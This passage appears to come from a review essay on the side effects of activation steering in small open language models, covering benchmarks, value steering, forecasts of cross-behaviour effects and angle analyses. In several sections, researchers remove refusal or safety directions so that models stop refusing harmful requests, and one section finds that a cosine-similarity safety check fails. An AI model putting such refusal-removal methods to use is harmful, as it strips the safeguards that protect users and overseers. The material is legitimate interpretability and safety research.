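| Extrinsic hallucination | Whether answers to questions drawn from Wikipedia are correct |
| Implicit bias | Whether the model relies on stereotypes in multiple-choice questions |
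| Explicit bias | Whether it agrees with toxic statements about groups of people |
| Social behaviours | Sycophancy, human-like self-description, favouring a company's products, prolonging conversations |
| Reasoning | Simple, expert-level and long-document questions |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, and distorting a user's opinion when rephrasing it |
| Normative judgement | Commonsense morality and political views |

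For the social behaviours, GPT-4o judges whether each reply shows the behaviour. A reply counts as sycophantic if it is even slightly dishonest to reinforce what the user already believes. It counts as human-like if it suggests that the model is a person or anything else other than a chatbot. The human-likeness test is the closest of all the tests to Kim and colleagues' questions about the model's own mind, but it uses ordinary replies instead of ratings. Siu and colleagues advise treating the results for social behaviours as trends, because each behaviour has only about 110 prompts and GPT-4o agrees less with human judges here than on the other tests that use an AI judge.

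Two of the five methods remove a direction and three add one. For each combination of model, method and goal, the researchers search for the layer, and the coefficient if the method uses one, that work best on a separate set of questions. In the standard setting, they first discard any edit that changes the model's output too much on ordinary prompts.

### Effectiveness and entanglement

The benchmark's two main scores measure success on the target and side effects elsewhere. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that an edit achieves:

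effectiveness = average of (steered score − unsteered score) / (1 − unsteered score)

An edit that raises a score from 0.60 to 0.80, or from 0.90 to 0.95, has an effectiveness of 0.5 because it closes half the gap to a perfect score.

Entanglement is the typical size of the changes on all datasets outside the target:

entanglement = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

Suppose steering changes three other scores by +0.02, −0.10 and +0.05. Their squares are 0.0004, 0.01 and 0.0025, which average 0.0043, so the entanglement is √0.0043 ≈ 0.066, or 6.6 percentage points. The changes are squared so that rises and falls don't cancel, as they mostly do in the plain average, which is only −0.01.

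But squaring also hides whether a change is good or bad. If the −0.10 were +0.10, the entanglement would still be 0.066. Large changes also count for more. Here the −0.10 makes up 78% of the sum of squares. And since squares never cancel, random changes add to the score. If an edit flipped 5% of the answers on a 110-prompt test at random, the result would typically move by about 2 points, so small entanglement values on the social tests mean little.

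Siu and colleagues also compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio can make an edit look better than it is when the target score was already high, because only effectiveness is measured relative to the remaining gap. One method had a ratio above 7 for reducing bias in two models, although no bias edit closed as much as 20% of the gap.

### Harmful and beneficial side effects

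Siu and colleagues repeated the calculation, separating harmful changes from beneficial ones. They left out political views, where neither direction counts as harmful. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero.

Harmful changes make up 52% of all changes by count and 84.3% of the total squared size, so harmful side effects were somewhat more common than beneficial ones and also larger. Similarly, in the invented example above, only one change in three is harmful, but it accounts for 78% of the total squared size.

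The next table shows the entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets. When political views are excluded, normative judgement includes only commonsense morality.

| Measured | Steering against refusal | Steering against hallucination | Steering against bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Commonsense morality | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
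| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | |
| Refusal | | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Steering against refusal accounts for about 58% of all entanglement through its effects on social behaviours and morality alone, based on the sum of the table's squared values. Without those two cells, the harmful share would fall from 84% to about two-thirds.

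It mostly improved epistemic integrity. Siu and colleagues don't explain why, but one of the tests in that group has the model rephrase a user's opinion, often a contentious one, without softening it, and a model less inclined to refuse may be more willing to do this.

### Social behaviours and morality

Social behaviours changed most, with scores falling by up to 76%, meaning percentage points, since the benchmark reports differences from the unsteered score. The average under refusal steering was 12.9 points. Sycophancy and attempts to prolong the conversation worsened most consistently.

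However, the average of 12.9 includes the three methods that add a direction, and these barely suppressed refusal. If these three also left social behaviours unchanged, the two methods that remove a direction must have changed those behaviours by roughly 20 points.

The benchmark results are consistent with the higher self-ratings that Kim and colleagues found after removal, because human-like self-description is one of the four social behaviours whose combined score worsened. This is only weak support, because that score also covers sycophancy, product promotion and prolonging conversations.

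Steering against refusal also lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26 points. This test measures how often the model, given a short ethical dilemma, picks the answer that people labelled morally correct. The loss was severe in Llama and negligible in Qwen, and agreement with toxic statements followed the same pattern. So steering a model to stop refusing harmful requests doesn't necessarily make it worse at judging right and wrong.

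The researchers also steered the models directly toward morality. Moral judgement scores rose by up to 21.2% in Llama, moderately in Gemma and hardly at all in Qwen. In Llama, two of the methods that improved moral judgement also increased both implicit and explicit bias. These two methods made the model invent more facts, but also made it more faithful to passages it was given.

Different methods can have different side effects even when they share a target. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against inventing facts, one method also made the model more faithful to supplied passages, while another made it less faithful. Both methods added a vector and improved the target score by about half its unsteered value. This agrees with the comparison between the consciousness vector and the deception features, where side effects seemed to depend on the vector and not only on the behaviour it produced.

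### Political answers

The political test uses 750 pairs of statements from TwinViews-13k. In each pair, one statement leans left and the other leans right. The model chooses the one it agrees with, and its score is the percentage of left-leaning choices.

The percentage of pairs in which a model chooses the left-leaning statement doesn't place it on a political spectrum, because the percentage depends on how the statements are worded. Milder left-wing statements would make any model look further left. Siu and colleagues therefore report only the change after steering, which is meaningful because the pairs stay the same. A model that moves 25 points to the right may still choose the left-leaning statement most of the time, for example if its percentage falls from 85% to 60%.

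Steering against hallucination moved these answers by as much as 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another. The clearest case was steering against intrinsic hallucination, which moved Llama right and Gemma left, although both models became more faithful to the passages. Siu and colleagues say the swings were greatest without the filter that discards disruptive edits, so the 25% and 28% figures may not come from the standard setting.

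Staying faithful to a passage does not imply a view on taxes or immigration. The training examples may be part of the explanation. In some, the right answer is to accept a passage that contradicts known facts, and in others it is to point out that a passage contradicts itself or lacks the answer. A vector built from both kinds could make a model more deferential or more sceptical, depending on which kind influences that model more, but the experiments do not test this.

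The benchmark's scoring of political answers is a bigger concern. Under standard settings, 35% of Gemma's steered replies and 67% of Llama's were not valid choices, compared with 0.1% of Qwen's. Siu and colleagues therefore ignored the replies and counted whichever option had the higher token probability, so Llama receives a political score even though most of its replies did not choose a side.

Counting only the more likely statement in each pair can also exaggerate a shift. Suppose a model gives the left-leaning statement a probability of 51% on 200 of the 750 pairs, and steering lowers this to 49%. The model's score drops by 27 points, even though each of those probabilities fell by only two points. Reporting the average probability of the left-leaning statement would show whether this happened.

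Steering could also shift the score by making a model favor the letter A or B. If each letter marks the left-leaning statement equally often, this preference would pull the score toward 50%. A model that started out leaning left would then appear to move right. The preference could not push such a model further left, so it can't explain Gemma's leftward shift if Gemma also started on the left.

### Reasoning

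Steering barely changed reasoning scores, with average entanglement below 2% in every case. A model broken by steering would presumably also fail simple science questions, so this result rules out broken models as the explanation for the other side effects.

The harder reasoning tests are less informative. On questions about long documents, Llama scored 26.1% before steering, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test could hardly show a loss of ability. The largest change on that test in any model was 6.1 points, or 11 of the 180 questions.

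The models also had to answer the multiple-choice questions with a single token, without reasoning first, so the results show that steering preserved quick answers. The benchmark has no test comparable to HI-ToM, on which Kim and colleagues' steered models did worse.

### Limits of the design

Siu and colleagues chose the datasets in advance, and none of them covers God, animal minds or the supernatural, so an edit could change every answer in Kim and colleagues' survey of those subjects and still have an entanglement of zero.

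All the models are small, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters in the main ones and 1.5 and 3 billion in the additional Qwen models. The researchers report that the best methods stayed largely the same across the three Qwen sizes. Individual results varied more. For one removal method, the ratio of effectiveness to entanglement when steering against bias was −2.75 in the smallest model, 0.54 in the middle one and 6.88 in the largest.

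The range of steering strengths tested may also make some models look less affected than others. For the methods that add a vector, Siu and colleagues scaled every direction to length one and tried whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3 in all models. Judging by Kim and colleagues' coefficients, and assuming their vectors were of similar length, a coefficient of 3 steers Llama strongly but Gemma only slightly. This would help explain why adding a vector reduced invented facts in Llama but hardly at all in Gemma, and why side effects on social behaviours and normative judgement exceeded 10% in Llama but were only about 5% in the other models.

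The benchmark has no random-direction control, and Siu and colleagues make no causal claim. They hypothesise that unrelated behaviours may share the same parts of the activation space, but they don't test this.

They also tuned each edit for its target. *FaithSteer-BENCH* notes that earlier steering benchmarks do not check whether a method stays reliable when its settings are fixed and conditions change, as in a deployed product.

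### Steering one value and testing the others

There is no agreed theory of how faithfulness to a passage, one of the practical goals in SteeringSafety, should relate to politics, but there is a theory of how human values relate to each other. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values such as achievement and power close together and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used this circle to predict side effects. They steered models toward each of 20 values and tested the other 19, which gives 380 pairs.

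With 20 values, neighbours are 18° apart. The predicted relation between two values k steps apart is cos(k × 18°), which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. In each test question, the model chooses between an answer that expresses a value and one that doesn't. The side effect is the change in how often it chooses the answer that expresses the value.

Abootorabi and colleagues compared two ways of making a steering vector. Four methods build it from differences between activations, as difference of means does, while three others train it to make the desired answers more likely. In Qwen3.5-9B, the difference-based vectors raised the target value by 9 to 12 points and the trained ones by 6 to 10. The difference-based vectors also changed the other values in roughly the pattern that the theory predicts, but the trained vectors' side effects showed almost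 no relation to that pattern.

According to the abstract, steering one value lifts compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. The main measures first subtract the average effect of steering each value and the average change in each tested value. Suppose steering toward achievement raises power by 8 points and universalism, a near opposite of achievement, by 4, while the average rise is 6. Subtracting that average leaves power at +2 and universalism at −2, so universalism counts as suppressed even though it rose.

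The subtraction makes sense for testing the theory, but it removes the kind of side effect that stood out most in Kim and colleagues' survey, a rise in nearly every rating. The measures would therefore miss the effect of a vector that made a model endorse every value more strongly.

Some of the difference in side effects may come from how strongly each method steered the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, three of the four difference-based methods moved the target by 18 to 20 points, while the trained vectors moved it by only 6 to 8. The scores are also imprecise, because each value seems to have had only about 20 test questions, so a single changed answer moves a score by 5 points.

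Related values can also move together without steering. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that pushing GPT-4o toward power lowered its universalism score by 1.10 and raised its achievement score by 0.49. GPT-4o's activations are not public, so the researchers presumably used prompts. A model trained on text about ambitious people may simply describe such a person consistently, whether researchers use prompts or steering.

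Some links between subjects are much less sensible. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models toward the political right or left, then asked them to choose between literal directions. Before training, the model chose right over left 44.5% of the time. Training toward the political right raised this to 47–49%, and training toward the left lowered it to 36–38%. Choices between clockwise and anticlockwise shifted in the same way. Choices between east and west stayed within half a percentage point of 50%, so the training did not just disturb the models' choices in general.

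Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, measured side effects in full written answers. They gave Llama-3.2-3B a set of 200 questions about climate policy and steered it toward one of four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, or duties to future generations. AI judges compared each steered answer with an unsteered one and chose which one emphasized a given value more. The target effect is how often the steered answer won on the value it was steered toward, and spillover is its average win rate on the other three. The net effect is the target effect minus spillover.

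| Difference-of-means vectors | Target effect | Spillover | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| As built | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9 points |
| Corrected for overlap between directions | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0 points |

Spillover of 49.4% means that steering left the emphasis on the other values unchanged on average, since two answers with equal emphasis would each win about half the time. Rises and falls may have cancelled out, however. The net effect was small because steering had little effect on the target value. Pan and colleagues instead conclude that ordinary steering produces substantial spillover and that their correction reduces it.

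This is surprising because the directions overlap so much. In the larger Llama-3.1-8B, value directions built in this and similar ways had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.85, so steering toward one value should have shifted the others almost as much. The side effect was smaller than cosine similarity would suggest. In Martorell and Bianchi's experiment, cosine similarity also failed to predict which pairs of feelings would be most strongly linked.

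Most of the improvement from the correction came from a drop in the other values, to 42.9%, while the target rose by only 1.6 points. A drop in emphasis is also a side effect, and by that measure the corrected vectors had larger side effects than the originals. However, a user who wants an answer focused on social justice may be happy for it to say less about economics.

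## Measuring and forecasting side effects across 67 behaviours

Abootorabi and colleagues could predict side effects among human values because a psychological theory describes how those values relate. No comparable theory covers most of what a chatbot does, such as asking clarifying questions or adding jokes. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how 67 such behaviours affect one another in three open models, then tried to predict those effects without steering the models.

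### The behaviours and the prompts

The 67 behaviours fall into seven groups: general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing and safety. They include giving minimal answers, showing empathy, refusing borderline requests, and taking initiative (offering suggestions the user didn't ask for). The models were Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B.

A side effect can appear only if the prompt gives the model a chance to show it. A request to fix code, for example, gives a model little chance to show empathy. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts each. One set has ambiguous requests ("Book me a flight."), and the others cover coding, questions about a supplied document, upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests.

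They built a direction for each behaviour by difference of means, from about 50 pairs of prompts, and added it at one layer near the middle of the model. They counted a behaviour as steerable only if its direction moved the behaviour's own score the right way. Of the 67 behaviours, 52 were steerable in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. They still measured the others for side effects.

For each direction, Ong and colleagues looked for the widest range of coefficients that kept the text fluent. They expressed each coefficient as a fraction of the activations' typical length. The upper end of the range was between 0.008 and 0.06 in Gemma-3-4B but between 0.3 and 0.8 in Qwen, so they compared the sizes of effects only within a model. They took five evenly spaced coefficients from each range and generated four replies at each, or 20 replies per prompt and about 128,000 per model.

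A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, then rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4. Each score is the expected rating, computed from token probabilities as in the earlier vampire example.

### How to compute one cell

The results form a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each cell holds a slope: how fast the measured score changes as the coefficient increases. For a single prompt, the researchers fit a straight line through the scores, and its slope is

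slope = Σ(c − c̄)s / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c is the coefficient for each reply, c̄ the average coefficient and s the score. Suppose someone steers a model toward thoroughness and measures how well it uses examples, with one reply per coefficient (the figures are invented):

| Coefficient | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for examples | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |

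The average coefficient is 0. The top of the formula is therefore −0.040 − 0.021 + 0 + 0.023 + 0.050 = 0.012, the bottom is 0.001, and the slope is 12.

The cell is the average slope over all 96 prompts. If that average is 5, the score changes by 0.2 points between the lowest coefficient and the highest, a range of 0.04 (5 × 0.04 = 0.2). Half of that range steers the model away from thoroughness, so going from no steering to the strongest steering changes the score by only about 0.1. Kim and colleagues compared steered models with unsteered ones, so their figures correspond to this smaller change.

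To exclude noise, the researchers compare each average with how much the slopes vary between prompts. Slopes of 12, 4 and −1 from three prompts average 5, but their standard error is 3.8, so the average is only 1.3 standard errors from zero and could easily be due to chance. If 96 prompts gave the same average and spread, the standard error would be 0.67 and the average would be 7.5 standard errors from zero.

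Each matrix has more than 3,000 cells to test. At the usual 5% threshold, over 150 of them would look significant even if steering had no side effects. Ong and colleagues therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a stricter threshold that keeps the expected share of false findings below 5%, and set every cell that fails it to zero. When they rebuilt the matrices from separate halves of the prompts, the cells ranked similarly in both versions (correlations of 0.73 to 0.86), and the 100 largest effects almost always had the same sign.

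### How common side effects are

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Side effects per steered behaviour | about 22 | about 32 | about 33 |
| Median size of a significant effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Significant effects larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Side effects are typically modest on a four-point scale, but there are many of them, and their number varies widely with the behaviour being steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed 9. The largest side effect in that model was a 1.09-point rise in initiative when the researchers steered it toward explaining policies clearly.

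These ratings come from a judge model, and the check against human ratings was limited. One of the researchers rated replies for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from a language model's draft ratings. The two sets of ratings met the researchers' standard for agreement, a rank correlation of 0.70, for only four behaviours. Only one of the nine strongest effects in Gemma-3-4B links two of those four: steering toward analogies made explanations simpler for novices, by 0.89 points. A second judge model from another company agreed with the first (0.93), but both models could misread replies in the same way.

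The side effects seem to depend on the vector's direction, not just its size. Ong and colleagues report that random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, roughly a thirtieth of the median side effect, even at 7.5 times the normal coefficient. However, this control used one random seed and covered only six of the thousands of cells.

Other experiments also found that random directions had much smaller effects than chosen ones. Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, removed small groups of directions, mostly ones linked to refusing particular kinds of request. In three models, removing random groups of the same size had effects 147 to 319 times smaller. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, steered the emotional tone of Moshi, a model that listens and speaks at the same time. An emotion classifier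 gave its unsteered speech a 60% probability of being neutral. Steering with four random vectors left this between 53% and 60%, while vectors for four emotions cut it to 13% or less.

Random vectors are not always so harmless, though. In the forum experiment on Qwen3-32B, emotion vectors and a random vector had statistically indistinguishable effects on yes-or-no answers. Kim and colleagues' survey lacked a random-direction control, and results from other models therefore can't replace it.

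### One pattern behind most of the change

Hundreds of side effects might be predicted from just one number for each steered behaviour, its strength, and one for each measured behaviour, its sensitivity. The predicted effect is the product of the two. If initiative has a strength of 2 and the use of examples has a sensitivity of 0.4, steering toward initiative should raise the use of examples by 0.8. If punchy writing has a sensitivity of −0.3, the same steering should lower it by 0.6.

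A single set of strengths and sensitivities like this accounts for about 64% of the variance in each of the three matrices. It separates elaborate answers from terse ones, so steering one way brings more initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and steering the other way brings minimal answers and punchier writing. Many of the side effects are the same change measured under different names, since a reply that explains more will score higher on several behaviours at once.

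After giving each measured behaviour the same weight, Ong and colleagues also estimate that just under five equally important patterns would produce the spread they found. When they shuffle the cells, the estimate rises to 23 to 26.

The main pattern remained after the researchers corrected for the possibility that the judge gives longer replies higher scores. They measured how each score depends on length in unsteered replies and subtracted that part from the scores of steered replies. The pattern then accounted for a larger share of the variance (71% to 76%). Overlap between the rating questions can't explain the pattern either, because when the judge rated unsteered replies on the same behaviours, the main pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance. Still, a steered behaviour's strength on the pattern correlated at 0.93 or more with how much steering toward that behaviour lengthened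 the replies.

Prompts can cause the same kind of side effect. In *A Concise Agent is Less Expert*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) asked three models to adopt one of 12 styles and had a judge model compare each reply with a neutral one. Although a short answer can be fully expert, replies from models told to be concise won only 25.6% of comparisons on expertise and 23.2% on helpfulness, where 50% would mean no change.

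In 43% to 50% of the significant effects, the pattern accounts for less than half of the change. In the two Gemma models this is especially true of safety behaviours, such as refusing and detecting harmful intent, so a developer who corrected only for length would miss much of the effect on safety.

### A affects B, but B affects A differently

In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness makes the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. A plausible reason is that a thorough answer has room for caveats, while a model pushed to express doubt may replace content with caveats, but the experiment doesn't test this.

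Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affect each other, 18% to 26% do so with opposite signs, depending on the model. That is 39 pairs in Gemma-3-4B, 95 in Gemma-3-12B and 53 in Qwen. A stricter test, which required both effects in a pair to hold up, confirmed all 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 it could check in Gemma-3-12B and 46 in Qwen.

Cho and colleagues also found reversals with prompts. Models told to be expert seemed more efficient than the neutral version (a 66.0% win rate), but models told to be efficient seemed less expert (a 34.6% win rate). Sharma and colleagues found that removing the directions for one kind of refusal could strongly affect another kind, while the reverse edit did little. Their six models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so asymmetry isn't limited to very small models.

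The similarity of A to B equals the similarity of B to A, so a forecast based only on similarity must predict the same effect in both directions. If steering toward thoroughness changes disclosure by +0.3 and steering toward disclosure changes thoroughness by −0.2, any such forecast will get at least one sign wrong.

### Why cosine similarity predicts so little

Researchers have often used cosine similarity to judge whether one steering direction will disturb another behaviour. Ong and colleagues tested this by fitting a line that predicts each effect from the cosine similarity of the two directions. They left out one behaviour at a time and measured how well the line predicted that behaviour's effects.

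Cosine similarity explained 6% of the variance in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen. Of the several variants the researchers tried, whitening worked best for the Gemma models, raising the figures to 22% and 23%. Whitening corrects for the steering directions all pointing broadly the same way. In Qwen, no variant did better than the plain version. Because the best variant differs between models, someone choosing one would already need measurements of the side effects they wanted to predict.

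Asymmetry alone can't explain such poor results. A symmetric measure predicts the same sign in both directions, so it gets one sign wrong in every opposite-signed pair, but it could get both right in every other pair. With 18% to 26% of pairs opposite-signed, the best possible symmetric measure would still predict 87% to 91% of the signs correctly. Cosine similarity must also be missing other information, such as what the later layers do with the added vector.

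A common safety check also fails. It treats a steering direction as safe if it has a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction. In all three models, that similarity correlated slightly negatively with the measured effect on refusal, from −0.22 to −0.11. Given the uncertainty, the true correlation could be zero, but the results rule out the clear positive correlation that the check depends on.

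Sharma and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing groups of directions. Overlap correlated with the size of the effect at 0.35 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.21 in Gemma-3-27B, while a Mistral model showed a different trend. Ong and colleagues cite work by Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim in which personality traits interfered even after the researchers had set their directions at right angles. Predicting how well steering works is an easier task, but Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, found that another simple measurement, the distance between a vector's positive and negative examples, did not predict this across 50 behaviours.

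Kuli's speech experiment seems to be an exception. The directions for anger, happiness and surprise were about as similar to one another as each was to a version of itself built from different speakers. Steering toward anger or surprise mostly produced speech that the classifier labelled as happy. The direction for sadness was clearly different, and steering toward sadness worked.

But even here, cosine similarity predicted only which group of emotions would be confused with one another. Surprise had the direction closest to anger's, yet steering toward anger gave happiness a probability of 33% and surprise 8%. Four emotions in one speech model are also too few to outweigh results from thousands of cells.

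### Forecasting without steering

Unlike cosine similarity, Ong and colleagues' forecast accounts for how the layers between the edit and the reading change the vector, and for how the model represents the measured behaviour in ordinary text. It needs only unsteered replies rated by the judge, between 1,288 and 2,039 per model.

The researchers first train a probe for each behaviour. A probe is a list of numbers, r, whose dot product with an activation (the a · b of cosine similarity) estimates the behaviour's score. They apply it to activations four or five layers after the one where they would steer. They also learn a map, W, that estimates the activation at this later layer from the activation at the earlier one. Because the map is linear, adding a given vector at the earlier layer changes the estimate in the same way whatever the starting activation.

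To forecast how steering along v will change a behaviour, they carry v to the later layer with W and read the result with the probe:

forecast = (W v) · r

The sign says whether the behaviour should increase or decrease. The size only ranks behaviours and doesn't give a number of points.

An invented example with two-number activations shows how this can capture asymmetry. Let the direction for thoroughness be (1, 0) and the direction for disclosing uncertainty be (0, 1), and let each behaviour's probe be the same vector as its direction. Suppose the map turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.4) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 1).

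| Steer toward | After the map | Read with the other behaviour's probe | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0.4) | 1 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 | Disclosure rises (+0.4) |
| Disclosing uncertainty | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 × 1 + 1 × 0 | Thoroughness falls (−0.5) |

The two steering directions are at right angles, so their cosine similarity is 0 and would suggest no side effect either way.

Forecasting changes in a behaviour requires only a probe for it, and a probe is easier to get than a working steering vector. The method therefore covers behaviours that the researchers couldn't steer.

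### How accurate the forecast is

The researchers tested the forecast by ranking the measured behaviours by predicted change, from the largest rise to the largest fall, and comparing this with the ranking by measured change. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table gives the average correlations for forecasts made without using any measured effects of the steered behaviour.

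| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Whitened cosine similarity | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Probe without the map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar steered behaviour | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

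The forecast beats cosine similarity in every model but remains far below the limit. Copying the side effects of a similar behaviour works better, but someone must already have measured them. When the forecast was instead used to rank the effects of different steering vectors on a new measured behaviour, it scored 0.27, 0.34 and 0.37.

All these figures exclude behaviours that the probes detect poorly, between 21 and 30 of the 67. With all 67 included, the scores in the table's fourth row fall to 0.22, 0.30 and 0.27. The score of 0.22, for Gemma-3-4B, is lower than the 0.26 that comes from predicting each behaviour's average change under other steering vectors.

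Among the tenth of cases with the strongest predictions, the forecast correctly predicted whether the behaviour would rise or fall 68% of the time in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 50% to 58% of the time.

Plain cosine similarity, however, got 66%, 75% and 67% of its own strongest predictions right, and the difference between the two methods is too small to distinguish from chance. The abstract's claim of "substantially higher accuracy than simple baselines" therefore holds against guessing the common sign but not against cosine similarity. Compared with cosine similarity, the forecast gives a better overall ranking and also covers behaviours without a working steering vector.

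The forecast's strongest predictions were much more reliable when the actual effect was also among the largest tenth, with 90% to 97% of the signs correct. But they included only 18% to 23% of those large effects, so a developer who checked only the behaviours with the strongest predictions would miss about four in five of the largest side effects.

The forecast is worst at predicting how large the side effects are. Their size depends more on which behaviour the researchers measured, which explains 34% to 49% of the variation, than on which behaviour they steered, which explains 5% to 15%. Some behaviours change easily whichever steering vector is used. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change identifies the largest effects better than the forecast does, though it again requires earlier measurements.

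Most of the error seems to come from the probes. Replacing the map's estimate with the actual change in activations under steering raised the score from 0.39 to 0.45 in Gemma-3-12B but lowered it slightly in the other two models. Refitting the probes using measured side effects instead brought the scores to between 0.65 and 0.70. The steered activations therefore contain most of the information, but probes trained on ordinary text don't extract it well.

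Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, had similarly mixed success with another approach. He predicted how cleanly 300 sparse autoencoder features in each of four models would steer, using statistics such as how closely other features' directions crowd a feature's own. A clean feature has a consistent effect across texts and disturbs few other features. The predictions beat simple baselines, but the most useful statistic differed between models. On new texts, the features he predicted to be clean were more consistent and disturbed fewer other features in GPT-2-small. In Llama-3.1-8B they disturbed fewer other features but were not more consistent, and in Pythia-70M the only confirmed gain was in consistency.

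### From behaviours to stated beliefs

None of the 67 behaviours is a belief about God, ghosts, animal minds or the model's own consciousness. The closest ones concern how a model handles claims, for example by correcting a misconception in the user's question. Ong and colleagues also used different models from those Kim and colleagues used, and they scored full replies instead of survey ratings. Applying their findings to the shifted survey answers is therefore an inference, and some findings transfer more easily than others.

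The split between elaborate and terse answers can't directly explain the General Social Survey results, because Kim and colleagues took those from the probabilities of single-token answers, which can't be elaborate or terse. It could affect the ratings of minds and the supernatural, where the models reasoned before answering, because a vector that made this reasoning longer might change the final rating.

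Side effects can be asymmetric, so a vector for believing in ghosts might not make a model claim to be conscious, even though the consciousness vector raises stated belief in ghosts. Kim and colleagues did not test this reverse case. They also support their account with angles between directions inside Llama-3-8B, but the weak results for cosine similarity suggest that such angles are a poor guide to how much changing one answer will shift another.

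The forecast could in principle cover survey answers, with one probe for each question. But a probe learns from differences between unsteered answers, and some models' answers vary little. Gemma-2-9B rated its own consciousness at 0.00 on average before any edit, so nearly all of its answers must have been the same. Duan's predictions were also weakest in Gemma-2-2B, another of the three models in the survey. Llama-3-8B, whose unsteered ratings lie nearer the middle of the scale, would be the best of the three for a first test.

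## Evidence from inside the network on why answers move together

Angles between steering directions predict side effects poorly, but Kim and colleagues use them to explain why a model's answers about itself, animals and gods change together. The four main explanations each predict a different pattern.

| Explanation | How steering one answer would change another | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|---|
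| Overlapping directions | The added vector lies partly along the other subject's direction | Subjects with more similar directions change more |
| Superposition | The model stores more features than it has dimensions, so unrelated features overlap slightly | Many small changes, some up and some down |
| Shared character | The vector changes what kind of speaker the model writes as | All answers change to suit one recognisable speaker |
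| Answering style | The vector makes the model affirm things or choose high numbers | Similar changes whatever the question is about |

More than one of these explanations can be true. Superposition is one reason directions overlap. A character or an answering style may also have its own direction, and the consciousness vector may partly align with it.

### Angles before and after instruction tuning

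Kim and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B from their survey with the pretrained version, which has only learned to predict text. This is the only part of the preprint that examines a model from before its safety training. In each version, they built four directions by difference of means:

- **Safety:** replies that refuse a harmful request, minus replies that comply with it.
- **Mind attribution:** replies affirming that robots, animals or oceans have minds, minus replies denying it.
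- **Consciousness:** built from the same examples as the consciousness vector.
- **Theory of Mind:** correct answers about what a character in a story thinks or wants, minus incorrect ones.

They then measured the angle between the safety direction and each of the others, and averaged it over the 32 layers. Two directions at 90° have no overlap, and two directions more than 90° apart point partly in opposite ways.

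| Compared with safety | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Change in cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind attribution | 100° | 110° | −0.173 |
| Consciousness | 94° | 100° | −0.096 |
| Theory of Mind | 86° | 86° | +0.001 |

The supplement gives slightly smaller changes for the first two rows (−0.167 and −0.082).

Kim and colleagues conclude that safety training made the model represent attributing a mind to something as if it were complying with a harmful request. If so, removing the safety direction could directly raise the model's ratings of how much of a mind something has. Removal moves an activation along any other direction by −p times the cosine similarity between the two directions, where p is the activation's position along the safety direction. After safety training, the safety and mind-attribution directions are 110° apart, which gives a cosine similarity of −0.34, so an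 activation at position 2 would move 0.68 toward attributing minds. It would move only 0.35 at the 100° angle found in the pretrained model.

The same removal would push the other way if the activation's position were negative, and the preprint does not report where activations lie when the model answers survey questions. For the survey, the researchers also removed a different refusal direction, one they built from harmful and harmless requests rather than from refusing and complying replies.

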